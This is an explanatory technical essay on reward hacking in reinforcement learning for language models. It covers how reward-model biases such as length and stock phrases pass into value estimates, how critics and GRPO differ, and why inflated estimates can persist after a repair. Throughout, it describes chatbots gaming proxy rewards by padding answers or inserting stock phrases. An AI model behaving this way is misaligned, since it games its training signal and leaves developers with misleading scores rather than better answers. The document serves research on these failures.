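# Reward hacking by learned value functions

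## Reward models, value functions and the ways they can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by giving its behaviour a numerical score, called a reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a video game, the programmer can often use the game's own score as the reward. Chatbots have no such score, so developers collect people's judgements of a chatbot's answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward in a way that fails the task. Many training methods also train a value function, which estimates partway through an answer or a game how much reward is still to come. When the reward model gives higher scores for an irrelevant feature, the value function can learn to give higher estimates for it too, and may keep doing so after developers fix the reward model.

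Suppose a chatbot's reward model overrates long answers, and a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. Four paragraphs on atmospheric pressure answer the question no better than "100°C". The intended reward, the score each answer would get if the designers could measure perfectly what they want, is therefore no higher for the long answer. But the proxy reward, the score used in training, is higher. Length is then a spurious feature, or artefact, because it raises the proxy reward without raising the intended one.

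The example is realistic. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small, openly available language model, against a learned reward model. Its average answer on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while its win rate, statistically corrected for length, fell from 40.1% to 33.9%. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark they scored without such a correction, its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. The larger Qwen3-8B also more than doubled the length of its AlpacaEval answers, but it gained about three points on the corrected measure, so answers can become both padded and better. Longer answers alone also don't prove that a reward model is biased. When a program checks the answers and supplies the reward, as in mathematics, Li and colleagues attribute the growth to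 long reasoning that slightly improves the odds of a correct solution.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, and optimising the policy, the part of the system that chooses actions (in a chatbot, the next token). People recognise a good answer more easily than they write one, so annotators usually give feedback by comparing two answers to a prompt and picking the better one.

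The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns such choices into scores:

P(a beats b | x) = e^r(x,a) / (e^r(x,a) + e^r(x,b)) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

Here x is the prompt, a and b are the two answers, and r(x,a) is the score the reward model gives answer a. P is the probability that an annotator prefers a to b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number into a probability. P is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if a leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction.

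The formula has no term that separates quality from features that happen to accompany it. Suppose annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The best fit then scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. This small difference does little harm while the reward model only ranks pairs like those it was fitted to. It matters once a policy is trained to maximize the score, because the policy can write answers longer than any that the annotators compared.

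Reward models' scores have correlated with length, independent of quality, from the first language-model reward models to current ones, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). How much of the training gain length can explain depends on the data. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, a set of general questions, features other than length accounted for only 2% of the gain in reward. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, they accounted for 53%, probably in part because answers there were already close to the length limit.

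### What a value function predicts

A reward model scores a finished answer, but training has to decide which of several hundred tokens deserve the credit. Value functions help with this. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, use these definitions:

- V(s) is the total reward to expect from situation s onwards if the policy carries on as it does now.
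- Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect if the policy first takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual.
- A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage: how much better action a is than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation.

For the chatbot, s is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, and a is the next token. Nobody knows the true values, so a critic, which is a separate network or output head, learns to estimate V. Training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and targets built from the proxy rewards. A perfectly accurate critic therefore gives a higher value to a half-written answer heading for four paragraphs than to one about to stop.

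The policy feels this through the advantage. The simplest estimate of it is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In this formula, r is the reward for the latest action, s is the situation before it, s′ is the situation after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Suppose the critic predicts a final score of 0.5 once the chatbot has written that water boils at 100°C. When the chatbot begins a second paragraph, the prediction rises to 0.7 because extra paragraphs have tended to precede high scores. The reward model hasn't scored anything yet, so r is 0 and, with γ set to 1, δ is +0.2. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, so the chatbot becomes more likely to start second paragraphs.

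That calculation uses one value estimate, V(s′), to judge the step before it, which is called bootstrapping. In Schulman and colleagues' method, the parameter λ controls how much the advantage estimate relies on bootstrapping. At λ = 0, it relies entirely on the critic's next prediction to estimate future reward. At λ = 1, it uses all the reward that actually followed, and the critic supplies only a baseline to subtract. An inaccurate critic systematically pushes the policy in a wrong direction only when λ is below 1. How far a critic that overvalues long responses can mislead the chatbot therefore depends on the developers' choice of λ.

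### Methods with a critic and methods without one

Deep Q-learning, a common method for learning to play video games, trains a network to estimate Q for every available action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the value network also serves as the policy, an error in its estimates can change behaviour immediately.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a policy and a critic together. It is called "proximal" because it limits each policy update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, at an upper bound when the advantage is positive and at a lower bound when it is negative. Early large-scale chatbot training, including OpenAI's training of InstructGPT, used PPO.

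Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers about boiling water have proxy rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, rising with length, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. The longest answer then gets an advantage of about +1.3 and the shortest about −1.3. Every token in an answer normally shares that answer's advantage. The chatbot moves towards longer answers just as it would under PPO, even though GRPO uses no value estimate. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes the two methods as differing only in how they construct the advantage.

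Dropping the critic saves compute, since a critic is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of open models largely gave up critics after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. Interest in critics has since revived. In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO, which uses a critic, generally did better than GRPO when each update drew on few attempts. GRPO often caught up with or overtook PPO as the number of attempts grew, but it needed more attempts to do so on longer and more complex tasks. Each attempt at those tasks takes a lot of compute, which gives developers of long-running agents a reason to bring critics back.

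Direct Preference Optimization goes further than GRPO and drops the separate reward model too, adjusting the policy directly on the comparisons.

### Where the fault can lie

A chatbot that pads its answers may do so for three different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

If the reward model is wrong, the critic can predict its scores perfectly and those scores can still be inflated. Retraining the critic on the same scores would not help. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons offers limited protection because, as Liu and colleagues explain, optimisation concentrates on the answers that the reward model overrates.

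The value function can also learn the wrong feature when the reward is right. Suppose a repaired reward model rewards only correct answers, but the long answers in the training questions happen to be the correct ones. A critic that tracks length then predicts the reward as well as one that tracks correctness, and their predictions differ only on new questions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of error in CoinRun, a game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later varied the coin and the position separately, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference.

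The policy can also act against the value function's estimates. Langosco and colleagues let the CoinRun agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. They infer that such a mismatch could cause failures even if the critic had learned the true values. Their experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it separately, because this critic was also wrong. The possibility matters for chatbots because developers normally release the policy without the critic, so a critic that has learned to assign lower values to padded answers has no influence on the answers users receive.

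This division also separates reward hacking from goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. A simple test is to score the bad behaviour with the reward used in training. The score will be high for reward hacking and low for goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner. When paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and accumulated negative reward.

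*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that reward hacking and goal misgeneralization can occur in the same system. The padding chatbot shows how the two can be hard to tell apart. While the reward model overrates length, the chatbot's long answers are reward hacking. If the developers correct the reward model and the chatbot still pads, its answers now score low, as in goal misgeneralization. But the chatbot learned to pad under a faulty reward, which the definition of goal misgeneralization excludes. Neither term neatly fits a habit that begins under a faulty reward and persists after the reward is corrected.

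### What can persist after a correction

Developers do make such corrections during training. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a Chinese language model, describes developers who watched for answers that grew longer without any gain in task success, and who recalibrated the reward model when they saw them. The claim that a preference for length "persists" after such a repair can have three meanings.

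Persistence can mean that the estimate remains, so the critic still gives a higher value to a partial answer heading for four paragraphs. A researcher can test this by feeding the critic matched pairs of partial answers. It can also mean that the behaviour remains and the chatbot still writes the four paragraphs, which anyone can check by counting tokens. Or it can mean that the ability to resume remains. In that case the chatbot now answers briefly, but brief retraining or a change of prompt brings the padding back sooner than a model without that history would acquire it. Shah and colleagues similarly define a capability as something a model can do well after tuning that is quick compared with learning it from scratch.

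None of these guarantees another. A chatbot trained with GRPO can keep padding its answers even though it never had a critic. A critic can hold an outdated estimate without biasing the policy if λ equals 1. Immediately after the repair, everything persists because no training on the new scores has taken place, so a claim of persistence needs to state how much further training the model has had. A claim that the model can still resume the habit also needs a comparison model that never learned it.

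### Where the research lies

Research on this subject is spread across several fields. Researchers have studied errors in value estimates mostly in games and simulated robots. Research on chatbots measures reward models and finished answers, and a separate line of work on AI safety studies goals that generalise wrongly. Researchers also disagree about terms. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking, whereas Langosco and colleagues say it is a distinct problem. Casper and colleagues sort the difficulties of learning from human feedback mainly under the feedback, the reward model and the policy, with no main heading for the value function.

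Much of the recent evidence on language models concerns models trained without a critic. For these, "value" can refer only to a disposition of the policy, such as a tendency to write at length, or to an internal signal from which a researcher can predict the reward. Li and colleagues trained Qwen models without a value network, and the smaller model's AlpacaEval answers still nearly tripled in length. To find out what a critic adds to such drift, researchers would have to train the same model on the same biased reward with and without a critic. Wei and colleagues compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO, which does not, but their reward in mathematics was the correctness of the final answer, so it contained no length bonus that a critic could learn from the reward itself.

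## Theory: how reward-model errors enter value estimates

An accurate critic inherits any bias in the reward, and how much it inherits follows from a short derivation. Write the proxy reward for taking action a in situation s as

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + e(s,a)

where r is the intended reward and e is the reward model's error. Now hold the policy fixed. Its value in situation s is the discounted reward to expect from there onwards:

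V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Its value under the proxy reward, V̂(s), is the same sum with r̂ in place of r. Both averages run over the same possible futures, because the policy and the environment are the same in each. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the errors:

V̂(s) − V(s) = E[e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …]

So the value error is the expected discounted sum of future reward errors. A learned critic adds its own error, c(s), which is the difference between its estimate and V̂(s). This error can be large even when the reward is correct. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on a simulated control task for up to 100,000 updates on only 1,000 stored samples. Its value estimates diverged to extreme levels, even for the actions in those samples. They suspect that the divergence began with inflated values for actions missing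 from the data, which the optimiser's momentum then amplified.

### How large the inherited error can get

If the reward model is never wrong by more than 0.05 per step, the resulting value error is at most 0.05 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.05/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, this bound is 5, a hundred times the maximum error in a single step.

This bound on the effect of reward errors is one half of a standard result called the simulation lemma. The other half covers errors in predicting the next situation, which don't arise when an agent learns from real attempts. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved that the usual bound is much looser than necessary for those prediction errors. With no prediction errors, their tighter bound also reduces to the per-step reward error divided by 1 − γ, and they construct a case that reaches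 it.

Reward-model errors can change an agent's choices when some futures accumulate more error than others. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the reward model overestimates every reward by 0.05. In a task that never ends, this raises every value by 5 and changes no choices. Values run from 0 to 100, so the error is 5% of the range for both rewards and values. If the agent can decide when to stop, the same overestimate adds about 0.5 to the value of a future with ten steps left and about 3.2 to one with a hundred steps left, so a uniform error biases the agent toward long episodes.

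The bound also assumes the worst case at every step, whereas the sum above counts only errors that the policy encounters. For deterministic environments and policies that choose actions without observing the state, *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) bounds the value error by the discounted average size of the reward errors along the policy's own path. The same reward model can therefore produce a small value error under one policy and a large one under another.

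### When one score arrives at the end

Chatbot training usually looks different, because the reward model scores only complete answers. Every error term is then zero except the last. With γ set to 1, as is convenient for a single final score, the value error partway through an answer is simply the error to expect in that score. Nothing accumulates, and the factor of a hundred disappears. If the reward model adds a fixed bonus b to answers that contain an artefact, the formula becomes

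V̂(s) − V(s) = b × P(artefact appears | text so far)

Suppose a chatbot has only two possible answers to a prompt. The honest answer has an intended reward of 1.0, and the reward model scores it correctly. The other answer has an intended reward of 0.4 and contains an artefact, such as a confident stock phrase. The reward model adds 0.9 for the phrase, so the answer's proxy reward is 1.3.

If the chatbot gives the artefact answer 10% of the time, the value at the prompt is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 1.03 under the proxy reward and 0.94 under the intended reward. The difference is 0.09, a tenth of the bonus.

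Suppose further that the artefact answer always begins with "Certainly", and that half of the answers beginning with this word are honest. Once the chatbot has written "Certainly", the chance of the artefact is 50% and the proxy value rises to 1.15. Once it has written the stock phrase, the proxy value is 1.30. A critic that has learned these values gives "Certainly" an advantage of +0.12 and the phrase an advantage of +0.15. Under the intended reward, the two advantages would be −0.24 and −0.30. The critic has thus learned to favour a beginning that contains no artefact, because the artefact often follows it.

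The two positive advantages add up to 0.27, the artefact answer's score minus the average score at the prompt. A method without a critic that subtracts the same average would also give the answer 0.27 in total, but spread it differently over the tokens. So when the critic is accurate, the push towards the artefact comes from the score, and the critic affects only how it is distributed over the tokens.

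### Picking the highest of several estimates

Even when a reward model is right on average, its highest score tends to overestimate the true reward, because a high score is more likely than a low one to contain a positive error. For a policy that ignores the scores, the positive and negative errors cancel on average.

If a reward model scores ten equally good answers with independent errors that are normally distributed around zero, the highest-scoring answer is overestimated by an average of about 1.54 standard deviations of the error. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. The average is 0.85 for three answers and around 2 for thirty, according to the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

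The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options really differ in quality. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) recalculates the expected disappointment when choosing among three options. It falls from 0.85 standard deviations when the options are equally good to 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. Over the same range, the chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 98%. The figures published a year earlier had understated the disappointment, giving only 0.22 for options one standard deviation apart.

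Picking the highest-scoring answer can improve quality and inflate the score at the same time. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the highest-scoring of ten answers scores, on average, about 2.18 of those standard deviations above the mean. Half of that lead is better quality and half is error, but the proxy reward shows only the total.

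Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and returns the one with the highest reward-model score. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) defines the "hacking gap" as the expected reward-model error of the returned answer, and proves that the gap grows without limit as n increases if the errors are normally distributed. The usual measure of success, how often the returned answer outscores a single ordinary answer, does not reveal this gap. The best of ten answers wins that comparison 10 times out of 11, whether or not the scores have anything to do with quality.

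In Q-learning, the selection happens inside the value estimate. The training target for an action is

r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions available in the next situation. As van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, explain, the same estimates both choose the next action and judge it. They cite a result from 1993: if the estimates contain random errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the target is too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of actions. With ten actions, that is roughly 0.8ε. They also prove that the source of the errors doesn't matter. When all actions are equally good and the estimates are right on average but not individually, the maximum is always too high. Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier situations. A uniform excess would do no harm, but in practice it varies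 between situations and distorts the comparison among them.

Double Q-learning reduces overestimation by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to evaluate it, so a chance overestimate in the first is unlikely to recur in the second. The popular version for deep networks evaluates the action with a delayed copy of the same network, which only partly reduces the bias, according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025). Neither version can correct a biased reward, because two critics trained on the same reward model will both learn that the artefact answer is worth 1.3.

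PPO's critic does not have this problem because it estimates the value of the current policy, and its targets contain no maximum. PPO still selects actions with high estimated values, but more slowly, through updates to the policy.

### How a learning policy enlarges the error

Return to the two answers. The artefact answer has a positive advantage, so training makes it more common, and the value error at the prompt grows along with it:

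| Share of artefact answers | Value under proxy reward | Value under intended reward | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 1.27 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Every row uses the same reward model, which overrates one answer by 0.9. The value error grows tenfold because the policy gives that answer more often. Auditing the reward model on the original policy's answers would have shown an average error of 0.09.

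Developers usually restrain this movement with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, typically the model before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues show that the policy that best balances proxy reward against this penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r̂/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. If the reference policy gives the artefact answer 10% of the time, this policy gives it 23% of the time at τ = 0.3, 69% at τ = 0.1 and 98% at τ = 0.05. The penalty limits the drift, but no positive τ brings the share below the original 10%, because the artefact answer still has the higher proxy reward. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude from their survey of countermeasures that reducing optimisation pressure does not repair an unreliable reward.

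Real chatbots can choose from far more than two answers, which adds a second source of growth. As Liu and colleagues point out, the optimised policy can move to answers that were rare or absent in the comparisons used to train the reward model. The reward model's errors are likely to be larger on these answers because it had little data on them, and selection favours large errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on familiar answers and 1.0 on unfamiliar ones of equal quality. The best-scoring of ten familiar answers is then overrated by about 0.15 on average, and the best-scoring of ten unfamiliar ones by about 1.5. A policy optimised for high scores will therefore tend to produce unfamiliar answers.

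One countermeasure is to subtract a margin for uncertainty, which changes Liu and colleagues' score to r̂ − λs, where s measures how uncertain the reward model is about an answer and λ (unrelated to the λ of advantage estimation) sets how cautious the score is. This should help with unfamiliar answers, but it seems less likely to help with an artefact that annotators consistently favoured, because the reward model has plenty of data on it and s is therefore small even though the score is wrong.

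However, the policy does not exploit every error. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analysed which answers gain probability during policy-gradient training, which includes PPO and GRPO. In its simplest case, training raises an answer's logit (the number the policy converts into a probability) at a rate equal to the answer's current probability times its advantage. For the artefact answer, with a probability of 10% and an advantage of 0.27, the rate is 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.027. If the chatbot gave that answer only once in a thousand attempts, the rate would be about 0.0003, some ninety times slower. The policy may therefore take a long time to exploit an error on an answer it hardly ever gives.

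If the proxy and intended rewards differ only on sufficiently improbable answers, training on either one provably produces nearly the same policy. But the threshold for "sufficiently improbable" becomes exponentially stricter as training lengthens, so this guarantee is of little use for long runs. The proofs also assume a single prompt, a simple linear policy and exact gradients. Even so, the result is a reason to look first for artefacts that the model already produces fairly often before training, such as stock phrases and extra paragraphs.

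### Value errors that change no decision

A value function can have large errors without causing bad behaviour. In the two-answer example, a bonus of 0.5 would give the artefact answer a proxy reward of 0.9, still below the honest answer's 1.0. The critic would overrate every beginning that might lead to the artefact, but training would still favour the honest answer.

Potential-based shaping is the general case of a reward change that cannot alter the best policy. Take any function Φ of the situation, called the potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

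r̃ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole attempt, every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first remains. Schulman and colleagues show that V(s) and Q(s,a) therefore both fall by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, stays the same for every policy. They credit Ng and colleagues with the 1999 proof that the optimal policy doesn't change either.

For a chatbot, such a reward might add 0.9 when the stock phrase appears and deduct 0.9 when the answer ends. After the phrase, an accurate critic's value estimate would include the coming deduction, so it would be 0.9 below the intended value. That error is as large as the worst one in the table, but it would not make the phrase more common, because the bonus and the deduction cancel. The reward model in the example never deducts the 0.9, so its bonus does not cancel. For the added reward to cancel in a task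 that ends, the potential must finish at the same level whichever answer the chatbot gives.

A researcher who finds inflated values in a critic therefore needs to compare its values for the actions available in the same situation before concluding that the inflation causes bad behaviour.

### When the critic's own mistakes reach the policy

Everything so far would happen with a perfect critic. The critic's own mistakes, c(s), reach the policy through the advantage estimate. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), Schulman and colleagues' method with the parameter λ, adds up the temporal-difference errors from the current step onwards:

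Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Each δ combines the proxy reward with the critic's estimates. The sum stops at the end of the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the calculation uses no value estimate past that point.

At λ = 1, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) sets out, the estimates for later situations cancel just as potentials do, which leaves the critic as a mere baseline. For other settings, inserting the mistakes c into the formula shows how far they shift the advantage estimate:

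−c(s_t) + γ(1 − λ)[c(s_{t+1}) + γλ c(s_{t+2}) + (γλ)² c(s_{t+3}) + …]

The first term depends only on the state before the action, so it shifts the estimates for all available actions equally. Its effect on the policy gradient averages out to zero, although it can add noise. The rest depends on where the action leads, so it can favour one action over another. This part is multiplied by 1 − λ and vanishes when λ is 1.

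Setting λ close to 1 protects less than that factor suggests. The textbook gives 0.95 as a common starting point. Suppose a critic overrates every text containing the stock phrase by 0.4, perhaps because the developers have reduced the bonus and the critic's estimates do not yet reflect the change. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, writing the phrase earns an undeserved advantage of 0.4. With λ = 0.95, the undeserved advantage is 0.16 if the answer continues for another ten tokens, and 0.398 if it continues for a hundred. Each later error has a small weight, but the same error repeats at every token and the contributions add up. The total depends on how many tokens the critic stays wrong for, compared with 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 tokens here.

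In the robotics text, the critic's mistakes can also enter its own training target, which is its previous estimate plus Â. At λ = 1 that target is the reward that followed, but at lower settings it also contains the critic's other estimates, including any mistakes in them.

Even λ = 1 removes only the critic's own mistakes. The reward still includes the reward model's bonus, so the artefact answer keeps its advantage of +0.27. Schulman and colleagues prove the cancellation for the plain policy gradient, but PPO's clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently, so a badly wrong baseline might still have some effect when the policy takes several steps on the same batch.

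### What it means for a proxy to be hackable

The example has a proxy that training can exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this idea a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) the same under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

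J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The definition requires that some change of policy raise the value by one measure and lower it by the other. The two-answer example meets this definition because any increase in the share of artefact answers raises the proxy value and lowers the intended one.

Almost every imperfect proxy reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value. Restricting the set to near-optimal policies does not remove this limit.

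The reduced bonus of 0.5 shows how strict this is. Suppose a blank answer is also possible and is worth 0 under both rewards. The proxy then scores the honest answer, the artefact answer and the blank at 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and the intended reward scores them at 1.0, 0.4 and 0, so both put them in the same order. But a chatbot that tosses a coin between the honest answer and the blank averages 0.5 under both rewards, while one that always gives the artefact answer gets 0.9 under the proxy and 0.4 under the intended reward. Switching from the coin to the artefact would count as progress in training but would make the chatbot worse.

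Unhackable proxies are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only two of the rooms is unhackable, because no plan can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the intended reward. A proxy that rewards cleaning only one room, the attic, is hackable because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

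The definition deliberately assumes nothing about how learning proceeds. It requires only that a bad exchange exist somewhere in the set, whether or not training would ever make it. With the bonus at 0.5, for example, a chatbot trained for long enough should end up giving the honest answer, whatever it does on the way. The definition also does not depend on the size of the loss, and it treats the two reward functions symmetrically, so a very good policy that the proxy underrates counts as much as a terrible one that it overrates. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

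Shang and colleagues describe cases in which training on a hackable proxy works better than training on the intended reward. When a mediocre answer is initially more likely than the best one, policy-gradient training on the intended reward can concentrate probability on the mediocre answer and stall there for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score prevents this stall, so the intended reward rises faster than if the policy were trained on it directly. When there are several possible answers, such a proxy generally counts as hackable.

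A value function can also be unsound when the pair of reward functions is unhackable. Hackability is defined in terms of J, the exact expected reward, and the definition doesn't involve a critic. For example, the CoinRun critic was trained on the intended reward, and a reward function paired with itself is never hackable, but the critic still went wrong.

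## Theory: why a value estimate can outlast its reward

Once developers remove a bonus from a reward model, the value function should correct itself. An agent that overrates an action keeps choosing it, receives less than it predicted and lowers its estimate. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this "corrective feedback", because acting on an inflated estimate collects the data that can correct it. If an overestimate lasts, either the agent never receives less than it predicted, or it does and its estimate doesn't change in response.

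### How quickly disappointment corrects an estimate

Return to the chatbot with an honest answer worth 1.0 and an artefact answer worth 0.4, to which the reward model adds 0.9 for a stock phrase. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chatbot keeps one value estimate for each answer and always gives the answer with the higher estimate. After long training the estimates are 1.0 and 1.3, so it gives the artefact answer. Then the developers remove the bonus. Each artefact answer now earns 0.4 and moves its estimate Q part of the way there:

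Q ← Q + α(0.4 − Q)

The learning rate α is the fraction of the gap that one update closes. With α = 0.1, the estimate falls from 1.3 to 1.21, 1.13, 1.06 and then 0.99. The fourth update brings it below 1.0, so the chatbot switches to the honest answer.

The estimate then stops falling, because the chatbot no longer gives the artefact answer and so never receives the low reward that would correct it. The estimate stays at 0.99, more than twice what the answer earns. This leaves the chatbot slightly prone to relapse. If the honest answer scored 0.8 once, its estimate would dip to 0.98 and the chatbot would go back to the artefact answer. One attempt would lower the artefact estimate to 0.93 and end the relapse.

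The switch takes about 400 updates at a learning rate of 0.001 and never happens at a learning rate of zero. Developers normally freeze a chatbot's weights when they release it, which amounts to a learning rate of zero. If they repair the reward model later, the released chatbot keeps using the stock phrase until someone retrains it.

### Alternatives the agent no longer tries

The chatbot switched after four updates because it already had an accurate value estimate for the honest answer. Suppose instead that it had barely tried the honest answer and estimated its value at 0.3. The estimate for the artefact answer now falls to its correct value of 0.4, which is still above 0.3, so the chatbot never switches. The behaviour persists because the estimate for the honest answer is low and went untested while the bonus favoured the artefact answer.

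A little random exploration solves this small problem. Two tries raise the estimate for the honest answer from 0.3 to 0.37 and then to 0.43, so a chatbot that tries that answer once in a hundred attempts would switch after about 200 attempts. But real answers are hundreds of tokens long, and picking an occasional token at random seldom produces a complete answer of a different kind.

Language models choose answers using a softmax policy, which converts logits into probabilities, rather than always picking the highest-valued answer. Such a policy can be slow to recover even if its critic is perfect. Let p be the probability of the honest answer. Once the bonus has gone, the honest answer's advantage is 0.6(1 − p), so its logit rises at a rate of 0.6p(1 − p). This rate is 0.15 when the two answers are equally likely. If the faulty reward has pushed the artefact answer to 98%, the rate is about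 0.012, which is about 13 times slower, and at 99.9% it is 250 times slower.

In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) tested policies stuck in this way. In one experiment, only one of three actions earned any reward on average, and the policy initially chose a worthless action more than 99.9% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, neither the standard method nor a version that used the exact gradient learned anything.

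In a second experiment, an agent learned to drive a car up a hill, and Garg and colleagues swapped the left and right controls halfway through the run. The standard method never recovered with the settings that had worked best before the swap. Their own method did, which they attribute to the critic's outdated prediction of a return of about −200, much higher than the agent was receiving. Their method makes the policy more random when returns fall short of the critic's prediction. An estimate that outlasts its reward can therefore help an agent adapt, if the training method uses it this way. A bonus for randomness, the more common remedy, did not appear to help the standard method. Garg and colleagues changed the controls, not the reward, and they did not test PPO.

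GRPO has a related difficulty because it learns only from differences within a group of answers. If the chatbot gives the artefact answer 98% of the time, 85% of groups of eight contain only artefact answers. All eight score 0.4, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. But when a group has one honest answer and seven artefact answers, dividing by the small standard deviation gives the honest answer an advantage of about +2.6. Recovery under GRPO might therefore be slow and erratic at first, then speed up as honest answers become more common.

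*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) gives evidence of a similar narrowing in language models trained with a program that checks their answers. Because the model learns from its own attempts, training disproportionately reinforces its performance on problems it could already solve, and the number of problems it can solve shrinks. The rewards were not faulty, so the narrowing can occur without an artefact. The finding suggests that a model may have fewer alternatives left by the time developers correct a reward.

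### Estimates that depend on other estimates

So far, each estimate has moved towards a reward that the chatbot received. With bootstrapping, most estimates move towards other estimates, which may be out of date.

Suppose the critic values the text at several points on the way to the artefact answer, and every estimate is 1.3 when the bonus disappears. Under one-step temporal-difference learning, only the last estimate moves towards the new reward of 0.4, and each earlier estimate moves towards the one after it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one update per attempt, the last estimate falls below 1.0 at the fourth attempt, as before. The estimate one step earlier takes twelve attempts, and an estimate ten steps earlier takes more than ninety. If the critic instead learned from the final reward at every point, as it does when λ is 1, all the estimates would fall below 1.0 at the fourth attempt.

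This is only a delay, because the correct value eventually travels back. Kumar and colleagues show that the problem can be much worse when one network produces all the estimates, because updating the estimate for one situation also shifts the estimates for others. Their example is a small tree with seven situations and two actions in each, where reward arrives only at the end of a branch. Every attempt passes through the root, but few reach any particular branch end. The network therefore often updates its estimate for the root using wrong values from further down, and those updates can spoil estimates that were already correct. Updating the ends of the branches first and working back to the root removes most of the problem.

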